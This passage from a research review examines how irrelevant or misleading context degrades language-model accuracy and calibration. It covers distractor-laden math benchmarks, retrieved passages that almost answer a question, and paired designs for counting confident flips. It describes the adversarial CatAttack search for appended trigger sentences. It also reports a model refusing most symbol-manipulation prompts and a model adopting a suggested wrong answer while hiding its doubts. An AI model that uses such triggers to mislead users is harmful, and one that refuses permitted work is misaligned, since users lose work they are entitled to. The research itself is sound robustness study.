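Under step accuracy, one wrong equation makes the whole solution count as wrong, even if the final answer is right, so these figures do not mean that GPT-4.1 gave the wrong answer 98% of the time. Yang, Huang and colleagues report that final-answer accuracy stayed relatively high. Step accuracy therefore overstates the damage for a user who reads only the answer. Every problem in the test had at least one distractor, so the test does not show how the same models would have scored with none.

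The paper describes the growth of the error rate $E$ with the number of distractors $m$ as a rough power law:

$$E(m) \propto m^{\delta}$$

A larger exponent $\delta$ means that errors grow faster as distractors are added. For Grok-3-Beta, $\delta$ was about 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five. The increase is plausible, but 0.49 does not match the reported accuracies. It implies that fifteen times as many distractors would multiply the error rate by 3.8. Grok-3-Beta's error rate at five steps rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. An error rate of 57% cannot grow by a factor of 3.8, so the accuracies are a safer guide than the formula.

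Training on problems with distractors made Llama-3.2-1B, the only model Yang, Huang and colleagues trained, much more accurate on such problems. After training on clean problems alone, it reached a step accuracy of 82% on clean problems of up to 15 steps, but only 36% when the problems had distractors. After training on problems with many distractors, it scored 82% on clean problems and 78% on those with distractors. On problems of 16 to 22 steps with distractors, its accuracy was still only 19%.

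Distractors also affected the arithmetic. Even when the model trained on clean problems followed the correct path despite the distractors, it made an arithmetic error about one time in eight, compared with about one time in fifty for a version trained with distractors.

### CatAttack: trivia appended to any problem

GSM-DC distractors are about the same shops as the question. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) instead looked for sentences that would cause errors in math problems on any subject. In their search method, CatAttack, GPT-4o proposed additions to a problem, DeepSeek V3 tried to solve the result, and a third model judged the answer. If DeepSeek V3 was still right, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times. The search succeeded on 574 of 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 could originally solve. The researchers then gave the successful versions to DeepSeek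 R1, a stronger model that reasons at length, which got 114 of them wrong.

A manual check found that only 60% of the modified problems had kept their original meaning, so in the rest a "wrong" answer could have been right for the new problem. From the valid cases, the researchers picked three sentences that could follow any question: financial advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175.

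They tested these sentences on 225 new problems with DeepSeek R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's output. The table gives each model's error rate as a multiple of its normal rate, assuming the paper lists its results in the same order as it introduces the sentences.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Savings advice | 1.7× | 1.94× |
| Cat trivia | 1.0× | 1.24× |
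| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0× | 1.24× |
| At least one of the three causes an error | 3.0× | 2.83× |

The cat trivia had no measurable effect on R1 and a small effect on the other model, although the paper's abstract says it more than doubles the chance of an error. The suggestion of 175 differs from the trivia because it points to a specific answer that is usually wrong. By the definitions used for retrieved passages, it is misleading rather than irrelevant.

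The tripled error rate in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. For R1, the rate rises from 1.5% to 4.5%, which is about seven more of the 225 problems. The row also counts a problem as an error if the model fails on any of three attempts. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single attempt, three independent attempts with no added text would produce at least one error on about 4.4% of problems. Rajeev and colleagues calculated the baseline from ten runs per question but do not explain how they combined them, so the results for the separate sentences are easier to interpret.

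The sentences also made responses longer. R1 used more than 1.5 times its original number of tokens on 28% of the modified problems, and o1 did so on 26%. In one original problem, R1 correctly gave the length of a triangle's side as 61. With the suggestion of 175 added, it produced a long response in which it derived 94, found a contradiction, mentioned possible miscalculations and settled on 175 because the problem seemed to suggest it. The last line gives 175 without qualification, so a user who skipped the working would not have seen these doubts.

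### Distractors written by a language model

Templates produce rigid sentences that a model could learn to skip. In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-3.5-turbo write a distractor for each GSM8K problem, and called the result IGC-MWP. They first prompted the model to add a condition that did not change the solution. They then used four more prompts to check whether the draft introduced a new quantity, made the problem harder, fitted the existing story, and had faults such as an ambiguous pronoun or an obvious hint that the condition was useless. When a draft failed, they gave the model the explanation and asked it to revise.

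The better additions are subtle. In a problem about someone who eats two large and two small pizzas, the added fact is that a medium pizza has 12 slices. In another, about reading a 120-page book, it is the number of lines on each page. The worked example in the researchers' first prompt is more doubtful. Friends split a $25 bill, and the added condition is a $5 service fee on any bill over $26. This condition is not clearly irrelevant, because a careful solver has to use it to find out that the fee does not apply.

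Llama2-7B, a 2023 model and the only one tested, scored 62.0% on GSM8K and 40.2% on IGC-MWP. Two earlier variants of GSM8K each lowered its score by only about 6 points. Yang, Li and colleagues attribute the larger drop to better distractors, but some of it may come from problems whose answers changed. In one draft, Betty's grandparents give her an extra $2 towards a wallet, which reduces the amount she still needs from $5 to $3. The checks caught this mistake and the draft was rejected. But GPT-3.5-turbo both wrote and checked the problems, and one of its explanations discusses a serial number that does not appear in the problem. The researchers treat the original solutions as valid for the new problems without further verification, so if similar errors slipped through, the benchmark would mark correct answers as wrong.

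### Current reasoning models

The drops reported in 2023 and 2024 no longer apply to the strongest models. *QMFOL* (2026) is the closest test of recent commercial systems, though it uses generated logic problems instead of arithmetic and adds up to 20 distractors to each. Each row of the table covers 576 problems per condition.

| Model | Accuracy, no distractors | Accuracy, 20 distractors | Wrong answers |
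|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% | 2, then 7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1% | 96.4% | 11, then 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% | 81, then 135 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 54.7% | 184, then 261 |

Distractors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 13 points when it answered without reasoning first, but by less than 2 points when it reasoned first. Even with reasoning, 20 distractors nearly doubled the number of wrong answers, and because accuracy was still above 96%, a user would have little reason to check any particular one. GPT-5.4 also solved at least one problem with distractors that it had failed without them, so the net figures leave out some changes in both directions. *QMFOL* suggests that distractors can prompt deeper thinking, though ordinary variation between runs could have the same effect.

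Results on Bangla word problems are less reassuring. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), which uses problems for grades 6 to 8, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each lost about 20% of their accuracy when the researchers added two distractors. *DAGGER* (2026) used an average of 2.7 distractors per problem, closely tied to the problem's people and objects, and reasoning models still lost 14 to 20 points. The problems used for training had far fewer naturally occurring distractors, an average of 0.21 by GPT-4.1's count. Both the models and the language differ from those in *QMFOL*, so the gap between the results could come from either, or from the distractors themselves.

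*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points to a similar divide between models, although it rearranges and distorts the text of competition problems instead of adding irrelevant sentences. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3% and 8% on average, while two open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, lost 53% and 47%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, largely because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Refusals count as failures in that score, although they do not mislead anyone the way confident wrong answers do.

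*Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, on simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant details, using a dataset that Gema and colleagues created for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). The model gave much more attention to the distractor when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. Unlike the five earlier studies, *Lost in the Noise* also measured uncertainty. Across its benchmarks, the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how widely probability is spread over the possible next tokens, rose as the number of related but unhelpful distractors grew.

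## Which retrieved passages do the most damage

In math word problems, irrelevant sentences on the problem's topic did more harm than irrelevant sentences on other topics. Retrieved passages are normally on topic, because a search ranks them by how closely they match the question. A top-ranked passage that doesn't contain the answer usually resembles the question in some other way.

### A score for a single passage

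Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, set out to measure how badly one such passage can distract a model. They give the model a question and a passage that does not contain the answer. The prompt instructs it to answer only from the passage, not from its own knowledge, and to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer is missing. The distracting effect of a passage $p$ for a question $q$ is the probability that the model does not abstain:

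$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

The score is 1 minus the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE". Computing it takes one pass over the prompt, and the model doesn't have to generate any text. If that probability is 0.97, the score is 0.03 and the passage is almost harmless. A score near 1 means the model would almost certainly answer from a passage that cannot support an answer.

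The score reflects the model's readiness to answer, not its confidence that the answer is right. It also depends on the model following instructions. Falcon-3-3B often answered no matter what the passage contained, so its scores were mostly near the maximum. A model that knows the answer may also give it from memory. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this would affect all passages for one question alike, so the score can still rank them. But they also apply fixed cut-offs across questions, treating passages above 0.8 as highly distracting and those below 0.2 as weakly distracting, and their argument does not cover comparisons between questions.

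### Where distracting passages come from

Amiraz and colleagues collected passages for 4,700 questions from four datasets and removed any that contained or implied the correct answer. They used three methods:

- **Ordinary search.** An encoder searched Wikipedia, and they took the highest-ranked passage without the answer. In some runs a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each passage together, first reordered the top 20 results.
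- **Answer-skewed search.** They subtracted the encoder's representation of the correct answer from that of the question, and searched with the result. This favours passages that are close to the question but far from its answer.
- **Generation.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote passages of four kinds. One kind covered a related topic, such as the birth of Abraham Lincoln's son for a question about Lincoln's own birth. Another described a hypothetical situation with a different answer. The other two mentioned a wrong answer, either to deny it or with a warning that it was uncertain.

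Of the generated passages, those with a wrong answer and a warning were the most distracting on average, and those on a related topic were the least. Passages from ordinary search were at least as distracting as most of the generated kinds. Search with the reranker produced the most distracting passage more often than any other method, although for about 48% of questions another method produced a more distracting one.

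Search results may be so harmful because some of them almost answer the question. In two published examples, the passage has the right subject and the right kind of fact, but for a slightly different event. One question asks when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The answer is April 2005, but the passage reports that newly dubbed episodes aired there from 29 September 2007. This passage scored 1.0 with all seven models tested. When Llama-3.2-3B read it after a gold passage containing the right date, it still answered 29 September 2007. In the other example, Qwen-2.5-7B dated the first airbag in a car to 1987 because a passage said that a Porsche was the first car with both driver and passenger airbags as standard. A few examples cannot establish that such close matches are the general cause, but this would explain why generated passages that were merely on topic were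 less distracting.

Passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down, and reranking made the top few even more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues suggest that an irrelevant passage that the search ranks highly is also likely to mislead the model. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, where BGE, an encoder, gave better search results than BM25, an older method that matches words, but also returned more distracting passages. With encoder-based search, over 60% of questions had at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten results.

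With the top five passages in ranked order, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 51.2% of questions correctly using BM25 and 68.0% using BGE, the better retriever. BGE's irrelevant passages were more distracting, but it also found the answer more often, and that outweighed the harm.

### The cost of one passage beside a gold one

Amiraz and colleagues then put a distracting passage in the same prompt as a gold passage from Natural Questions. They tested both orders and averaged the results.

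| Model | Gold only | With a weakly distracting passage | With a highly distracting passage | Loss in points, highly distracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% | 11.5 |
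| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% | 8.7 |

A single highly distracting passage lowered every model's score by at least 5.9 points, even though the prompt also contained the answer. The 3-billion-parameter models lost the most, but the 70-billion-parameter model lost almost as much as the 8-billion-parameter one. Some of the highly distracting passages were generated and mention a wrong answer, so related passages that point to no answer do not account for all of the losses.

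The models largely agreed on which passages were most distracting, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the effect is mostly a property of the passage. Individual passages can still affect models very differently. One generated passage called it a misconception that a Willie Nelson song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Its score was 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Falcon-3-3B answered with that film even though the prompt also contained a gold passage.

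The damage can be greater when none of the retrieved passages contains the answer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on the language model of that name, found that adding retrieved documents without the answer lowered scores on factual questions by 30–40% in relative terms, compared with asking the same questions without documents. The prompt also included four solved examples whose documents did contain the answers, which may have led the model to expect an answer in the last set too. Training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%.

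Amiraz and colleagues found a similar sign that distracting passages keep a model from giving answers it has already learned. On Natural Questions prompts with no gold passage, Llama-3.1-8B got 12.8% right. Training on 800 other questions with highly distracting passages raised this to 32.0%, while training with ordinary search results raised it only to 21.0%. The 800 questions could not have taught the model many of the test answers, so it had probably learned them earlier.

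### Whether random documents can help

If passages close to the question are harmful, unrelated ones should be safer. *The Power of Noise* reported that unrelated passages could even improve accuracy. It tested four small open models on 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, adding either related passages without the answer or random Wikipedia passages to a gold passage. The table gives accuracy for Llama 2 7B.

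| Added to the gold passage | Gold passage next to the question | Gold passage farthest from the question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 related passage | 42.8% | 45.9% |
| 14 related passages | 41.2% | 25.8% |
| 1 random passage | 48.6% | 47.3% |
| 14 random passages | 58.6% | 35.3% |

Even with this model, random passages helped only when the gold passage was next to the question. In that arrangement, 14 random passages raised accuracy by about 2 points, but a single random passage lowered it by almost 8. Random passages placed between the gold passage and the question lowered accuracy by 21 points. Another model, MPT, improved in most arrangements, while Falcon got worse in all of them.

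The paper's best-known figure, a relative gain of up to 35%, comes from a different test in which a gold passage was not guaranteed. Llama 2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly with the top four search results and 25.3% with 15 random passages added, a gain of less than 7 percentage points. Strings of random words also helped, so the benefit did not depend on the meaning of the added text. The researchers guessed that extra text might stop the model from concentrating its attention too narrowly. The entropy of the attention scores, a measure of how widely attention is spread, roughly tripled when they added random documents, but they did not consider the question settled.

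Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these results and traced much of the benefit to the experiment's settings. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. The software cut off every answer after 15 tokens, and the prompt lacked the formatting that chat models are trained on. These settings lowered scores even when the prompt contained only the gold passage, which left room for extra text to look helpful.

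The problem was clearest with Llama 3 8B. Under the original settings, it answered 14.6% of questions correctly with the gold passage alone and 67.9% with 14 random passages. But 73.6% of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a blank line followed by a copy of the length instruction. Mazuryk and colleagues then used chat formatting, allowed 100 tokens and dropped the "NO-RES" instruction.

| Model | Gold passage only | With 14 random passages |
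|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon 3 | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 87.1% | 86.8% |

The benefit disappeared, and adding fourteen random passages now lowered scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a different prompt that told models to say when they were unsure, Qwen2.5 still gained about 2 points from random text, while Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon 3 did slightly worse and Llama 2 lost 5 points. In these later tests, the gold passage was always next to the question, the position in which random text does the least harm. Mazuryk and colleagues also did not repeat the test with real search results under the new settings, so the claim of a 35% gain is doubtful but not directly refuted. The original settings may also have exaggerated the harm from related passages, since the tests of those passages used the same 15-token limit.

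### NoisyBench: random documents, old chats and related text

*Lost in the Noise* extends the comparison to reasoning models and tasks beyond retrieval. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, contains 2,766 questions from 11 datasets covering retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use. The researchers tested seven models on each question alone and with each of three kinds of distractor: 100 random documents, 20 random chat histories from other users, or related but unhelpful text. For the retrieval questions, the related text came from the original datasets. For reasoning and alignment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it, and automatic checks removed cases where it changed or revealed the answer.

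Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9.0% with random documents, 19.6% with random chats and 38.3% with related distractors. These averages are harmonic means, which divide the number of scores $n$ by the sum of their reciprocals:

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/x_i}$$

A score $x_i$ close to zero has a very large reciprocal, so one such score can dominate the result. The table shows the published falls, with the fall in the ordinary average of the same 11 scores in brackets.

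| Model | Random documents | Random chats | Related distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0% (7.5%) | 19.6% (16.1%) | 38.3% (28.9%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% (8.2%) | 19.3% (17.1%) | 35.4% (26.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.3% (15.2%) | 17.9% (13.2%) | 34.2% (24.7%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1% (13.0%) | 23.8% (19.0%) | 30.3% (20.6%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 15.2% (14.3%) | 16.1% (15.4%) | 40.5% (36.3%) |
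| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 22.6% (21.9%) | 20.4% (18.0%) | 43.9% (35.8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% (25.4%) | 29.2% (23.3%) | 80.6% (44.7%) |

The paper's claim that performance can drop by up to 80% is based on the 80.6% in the last row. Most of that drop comes from one tool-use test in a simulated shop, where the model's score fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The ordinary average still fell by 44.7%.

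Related distractors did the most damage by either average, but not on every task. They produced the lowest score in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and retrieval dataset, and in 29 of the other 56 combinations. On MultihopRAG, whose questions need facts from several documents, they lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0% to 33.0%, while gpt-oss-120b lost less than 5 points. Random documents hurt DeepSeek-R1 most on the same dataset, lowering its score from 70.0% to 41.0%. On a test for signs of a survival instinct, random chats lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4% to 53.7%, but related text barely affected it.

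*Lost in the Noise* also argues that random text alone can make a model misaligned. It cites drops on BBQ, a test of social bias, to 60.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.7% for DeepSeek-R1, but both models were given related distractors in those tests. With random documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0% to 90.0% and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0% to 87.0%.

Two features of the benchmark make its numbers hard to compare with other studies. Questions in the random conditions came with 100 documents or 20 conversations, so the kinds of text may differ in length as well as relevance. On all but the two tool-use datasets, a question counts as solved if any of a fixed number of attempts, often eight, is right. A user who asks once could therefore see a right answer turn wrong while the score stays the same.

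To test relevance more directly, the researchers used an encoder to measure how similar each distractor was to its question, and sorted the pairs into five groups. Accuracy fell and the models' reasoning grew longer from the least similar group to the most similar. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, which suggests that the models spent the extra reasoning on text that looked useful. But the groups mix all three kinds of distractor, so similarity may partly reflect other differences between random documents, chats and text written to mislead.

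### Topic against length in long documents

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, separated the effect of topic from that of length by using whole documents of similar size. They took 270 questions about 85 long documents, such as financial reports and research papers, and gave each model the source document alone or with two or four others. The added documents were either on the same topic or drawn at random from the on-topic sets for other questions, so both kinds came from the same pool and were 10 to 40 pages long.

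| Documents in the prompt | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Source and 2 random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Source and 2 on-topic | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Source and 4 random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Source and 4 on-topic | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

Two on-topic documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 3.0 points more than two random ones did, and with four documents the gap was 4.1 points (11 questions). Across both document counts, the difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.016$), but Luo and colleagues focused on gpt-5-mini because its scores varied the most, which makes the result look stronger than it would if they had chosen the model in advance. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better with four on-topic documents than with four random ones, and grok-4.3 did slightly better with two.

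The prompts also differed in length. Page counts were close, but the prompts with two on-topic documents contained about 11% more text than those with two random ones. Each figure comes from a single run. *MUDDLE* therefore gives only weak evidence that topic matters in long documents, but good evidence that the effect is small for these models. The prompt allowed "Not answerable" but the scoring counted it as an error, so some of the lost points may be refusals.

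### How many passages, and where

Each additional search result may contain the answer, but it may also distract the model, so the best number of results depends on the search method. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that accuracy peaked at one or two documents with its strongest search method and at about three with ColBERT. With BM25, the weakest method, accuracy was still rising at five. Later results mostly add distraction when the first usually contains the answer, but they may supply the answer when the first often lacks it.

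Adding related passages does the most damage when the prompt contains few of them. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with one gold passage and a mixture of related passages and harmless text. They kept the length fixed and raised the share of related passages in that mixture from zero to 100%. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, the first 10% caused 58% of the total loss in performance, compared with the 10% expected if every related passage did equal harm. The same pattern appeared across most models and datasets.

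Gao and colleagues explain this through attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its input. When the related share of the distractor text is $r$, the gold passage's weight is roughly

$$\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-r)\,a + r\,b + c}$$

where $a$ is the competing weight if all the distractor text is harmless, $b$ is the weight if all of it is related, and $c$ comes from the question and instructions. Because $b$ is much larger than $a$, even a small $r$ makes the denominator grow quickly. In Llama-3.1-8B, a token from a related passage competed about 340 times as strongly as one from filler sentences about green grass and blue sky. At that ratio, related passages making up a tenth of the distractor text would take about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors. The measured losses in accuracy are less concentrated than that, so attention weight is only part of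 the explanation.

Prompt length also did harm by itself. Gao and colleagues started with two prompts of 131,000 tokens, one with mostly related passages and the other with mostly random ones. They removed related passages from the first and random passages from the second. Performance improved about equally with both prompts as they were shortened to 47,000 tokens. Removing related passages had a benefit beyond shortening the prompt only at 27,000 tokens, when almost no related passages remained. This fits the idea that a few related passages do most of the harm, but it conflicts with *MUDDLE*, in which random documents did little harm to gpt-5-mini. The two studies had no models or documents in common.

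A distractor's position has a clear effect on accuracy in controlled tests. Models tend to use text at the beginning or end of a prompt more than text in the middle, and Cuconasu and colleagues found that this includes distractors. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B five passages, placing the one gold passage in each position in turn. When the other passages were all weak distractors, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.7%. A highly distracting passage in the middle lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on average, and one in the last position, nearest the question, lowered it by 7.4.

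That difference matters less with real search results. Cuconasu and colleagues tried several orders for the top five passages. Putting the most likely gold passages in the best positions did not work significantly better than shuffling, and neither did putting the most likely distractors in the worst positions. Gold passages and highly distracting ones both tend to rank near the top, so an order that favours one also favours the other.

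### Ranking the features

No study has varied all of these features together, so the ranking below combines results from different models and questions. High search rank has no separate row because it mainly indicates that a passage closely resembles the question.

| Distractor feature, most damaging first | Effect on accuracy | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It almost answers the question, with a distracting-effect score above 0.8 | 5.9 to 11.5 points lost from one passage beside a gold one | Strong for the score, which held across seven open models, though on one dataset. Weak for the explanation, which rests on examples. |
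| It is on the question's topic | From no clear effect in *MUDDLE* to a loss of 51 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MultihopRAG | Strong that related text is usually worse for retrieval questions. Weak on the size, and mixed for other tasks. |
| Other related passages accompany it | The first few do most of the harm | Moderate, from open models with very long prompts. |
| It adds a lot of irrelevant text | From a gain of 2 points to a loss of 5 with 14 random passages and relaxed answer limits, and much larger losses in some NoisyBench tests | Weak, because results conflict and length often varies with the kind of text. |
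| It stands at the end of the prompt instead of the middle | About 1 more point lost | Moderate in controlled tests, with no reliable gain from reordering real search results. |

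## How to count answers that turn wrong while confidence stays high

If a distractor lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 70%, then for every 100 questions, 10 right answers may have turned wrong, or 25 may have turned wrong while 15 wrong answers turned right. The fall in accuracy also doesn't show how confident the model was in its new wrong answers. To find out, researchers have to follow each question separately.

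### Asking every question twice

In a paired design, researchers ask a model each question once without the distractor and once with it, and change nothing else in the prompt. Each time, they record the answer, whether it is right, the model's confidence, and whether the model abstained. Because both conditions use the same questions, differences in question difficulty cannot explain the result.

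The count also has to use the same measure of confidence throughout. Tran (2026, *Not One Belief*) compared several confidence measures on the same conversations. One extra message from the user lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for verbal confidence, raised it for token probabilities and barely changed it for P(True).

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, always with a confidence of either 90% or 60%, and the results are as follows.

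| | Right with distractor | Wrong with distractor | Abstained with distractor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right without distractor | 57 | 12 | 3 | 72 |
| Wrong without distractor | 6 | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Abstained without distractor | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 63 | 27 | 10 | 100 |

The number of right answers fell by a net 9, from 72 to 63. The model lost 15 right answers, 12 to errors and 3 to abstention, and gained 6 others.

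Gains and losses cancel in real models too. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose by 8.5 points overall but fell by an average of 21.5 points on the tenth of questions that the added text harmed most.

### The rate of confident flips

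In the invented example, the model gave 9 of its 12 new wrong answers at 90% confidence and the other 3 at 60%. The rate of confident right-to-wrong flips is the share of initially right answers that turn wrong at or above a chosen confidence $\tau$:

$$F(\tau) = \frac{\#\{\text{right without, wrong with, confidence with} \ge \tau\}}{\#\{\text{right without}\}}$$

With $\tau$ at 80%, the rate is 9 out of 72, or 12.5%. The 3 right answers that became abstentions stay in the denominator but do not count as flips, because the user did not receive a wrong answer.

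A stricter version requires high confidence both before and after the distractor is added. Suppose that, of the 12 flipped answers, 6 stayed at 90% confidence, 3 rose from 60% to 90%, and 3 stayed at 60%. The model originally gave 54 right answers at 90% confidence, so the stricter rate is 6 out of 54, or 11%.

Average confidence on the 12 flipped questions rose from 75% to 82.5%. Researchers should report this change separately, because the average over all questions can be very different. When a user in Tran's experiment argued for a wrong answer, P(True) fell by about 0.26 on average, but by 0.85 on the questions where the model switched from right to wrong. The drop in confidence was therefore a much stronger sign of these errors than the average suggests.

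The rate also depends on the denominator. The same 9 confident flips are 12.5% of the initially right answers, 75% of the flips and a third of all wrong answers given with the distractor. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) picked questions that a model could reliably answer and asked them again in a different setting, such as a message in a childlike tone. Between 10% and 40% of the resulting wrong answers were above their certainty threshold. This share of errors does not show how many right answers turned wrong.

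Questions the model already gets wrong cannot turn wrong, so including them shrinks the measured effect. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.6 points across the model-problem pairs that had a difficulty rating. The loss rose to 17.1 points after excluding pairs where the model never solved the problem without the passage, and to 21.4 after excluding those where it did so less than half the time. Part of the increase may be luck, because selecting pairs by success without the passage favours those where the model happened to do unusually well.

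Researchers also have to choose the confidence threshold, preferably before they see the flips. Simhi and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the threshold that minimised the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. Using equal numbers can change which threshold this rule selects. In the invented example without the distractor, a threshold of 80% misplaces 24 answers (6 wrong ones above it and 18 right ones below). A threshold of 50% misplaces only the 18 wrong ones, so the rule would choose 50% and treat every answer as confident. If the researchers sampled 18 right answers to match the 18 wrong ones, the 80% threshold would misplace only about 10.5 answers, and the rule would choose it.

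### What the usual scores show

The table gives the standard scores for the same example, leaving out abstentions.

| | Without distractor | With distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Without the distractor, the model is perfectly calibrated. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 30 at 60%, of which 18 are right. With the distractor it still gives 60 answers at 90%, but only 45 of them are right. The other group is unchanged, so the whole calibration error comes from the confident answers:

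$$\text{ECE} = \frac{60}{90}\,|0.75 - 0.90| + \frac{30}{90}\,|0.60 - 0.60| = 0.10$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) rises by exactly as much as accuracy falls, because confidence stays the same. Average confidence alone would not show the drop in accuracy.

ECE and AUROC detect the damage here, but they can also miss confident flips or get worse when no confident flips occur. The cases in the next table are invented, and the third starts from the 90 answers above.

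| What the distractor does | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Confident flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 answers stay at 80% confidence, but right answers fall from 90 to 70 | 80% → 80% | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 20 |
| No answer changes and 90 of 100 are right, but confidence falls from 90% to 60% | 90% → 60% | 0.00 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 |
| The model abstains on the 30 questions it had answered at 60% | 80% → 90% | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.71 → 0.50 | 0 |

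In the first case, the model goes from 10 points underconfident to 10 points overconfident, so ECE stays the same while 20 right answers turn wrong. In the second, ECE gets much worse only because the model becomes too cautious. In the third, the doubtful answers are gone, so average confidence rises and AUROC falls to chance, although the remaining answers are as reliable as before.

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which tests minor changes to French text, reports a smaller version of the first case. Among Qwen3-14B's answers with confidence between 40% and 50%, average confidence was about 46% with both the original and the heavily edited text, but accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. The model went from slightly underconfident to clearly overconfident in this range.

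### Other reasons an answer can flip

Even in a paired design, an answer can turn wrong because the added text changed the correct answer, as some clauses in math benchmarks arguably do, rather than because it distracted the model. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) guards against this by barring irrelevant context from mentioning the right answer, the planted wrong answer, or any decisive number or name. People should still check the results.

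Answers can also flip by chance. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Selecting answers that were right at first makes chance flips more common, because some of those answers were right by luck. This probably happened in GSM-IC. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* found that right-to-wrong flips were concentrated where the model's top two options had similar probabilities.

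Researchers can measure this variation by repeating the prompt without the distractor. Suppose 4 of the 72 right answers turn wrong on the repeat, 2 of them at 90% confidence. Then sampling alone could account for about 2 of the 9 confident flips.

Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question without added text and 20 with it. To correct for chance, they repeatedly drew mock "before" and "after" groups from the answers without added text and subtracted the average difference from their results. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 lost only 2.1 points overall but, after this correction, 26.2 points on the tenth of questions where it did worst.

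The remaining flips could come from the length of the added text rather than its content. A third version of each prompt, with neutral text of the same length, separates these two effects. If 5 answers in the example flipped confidently with the neutral text, about 2 of the original 9 flips would be due to sampling, 3 to extra text of any kind, and 4 to the distractor's content.

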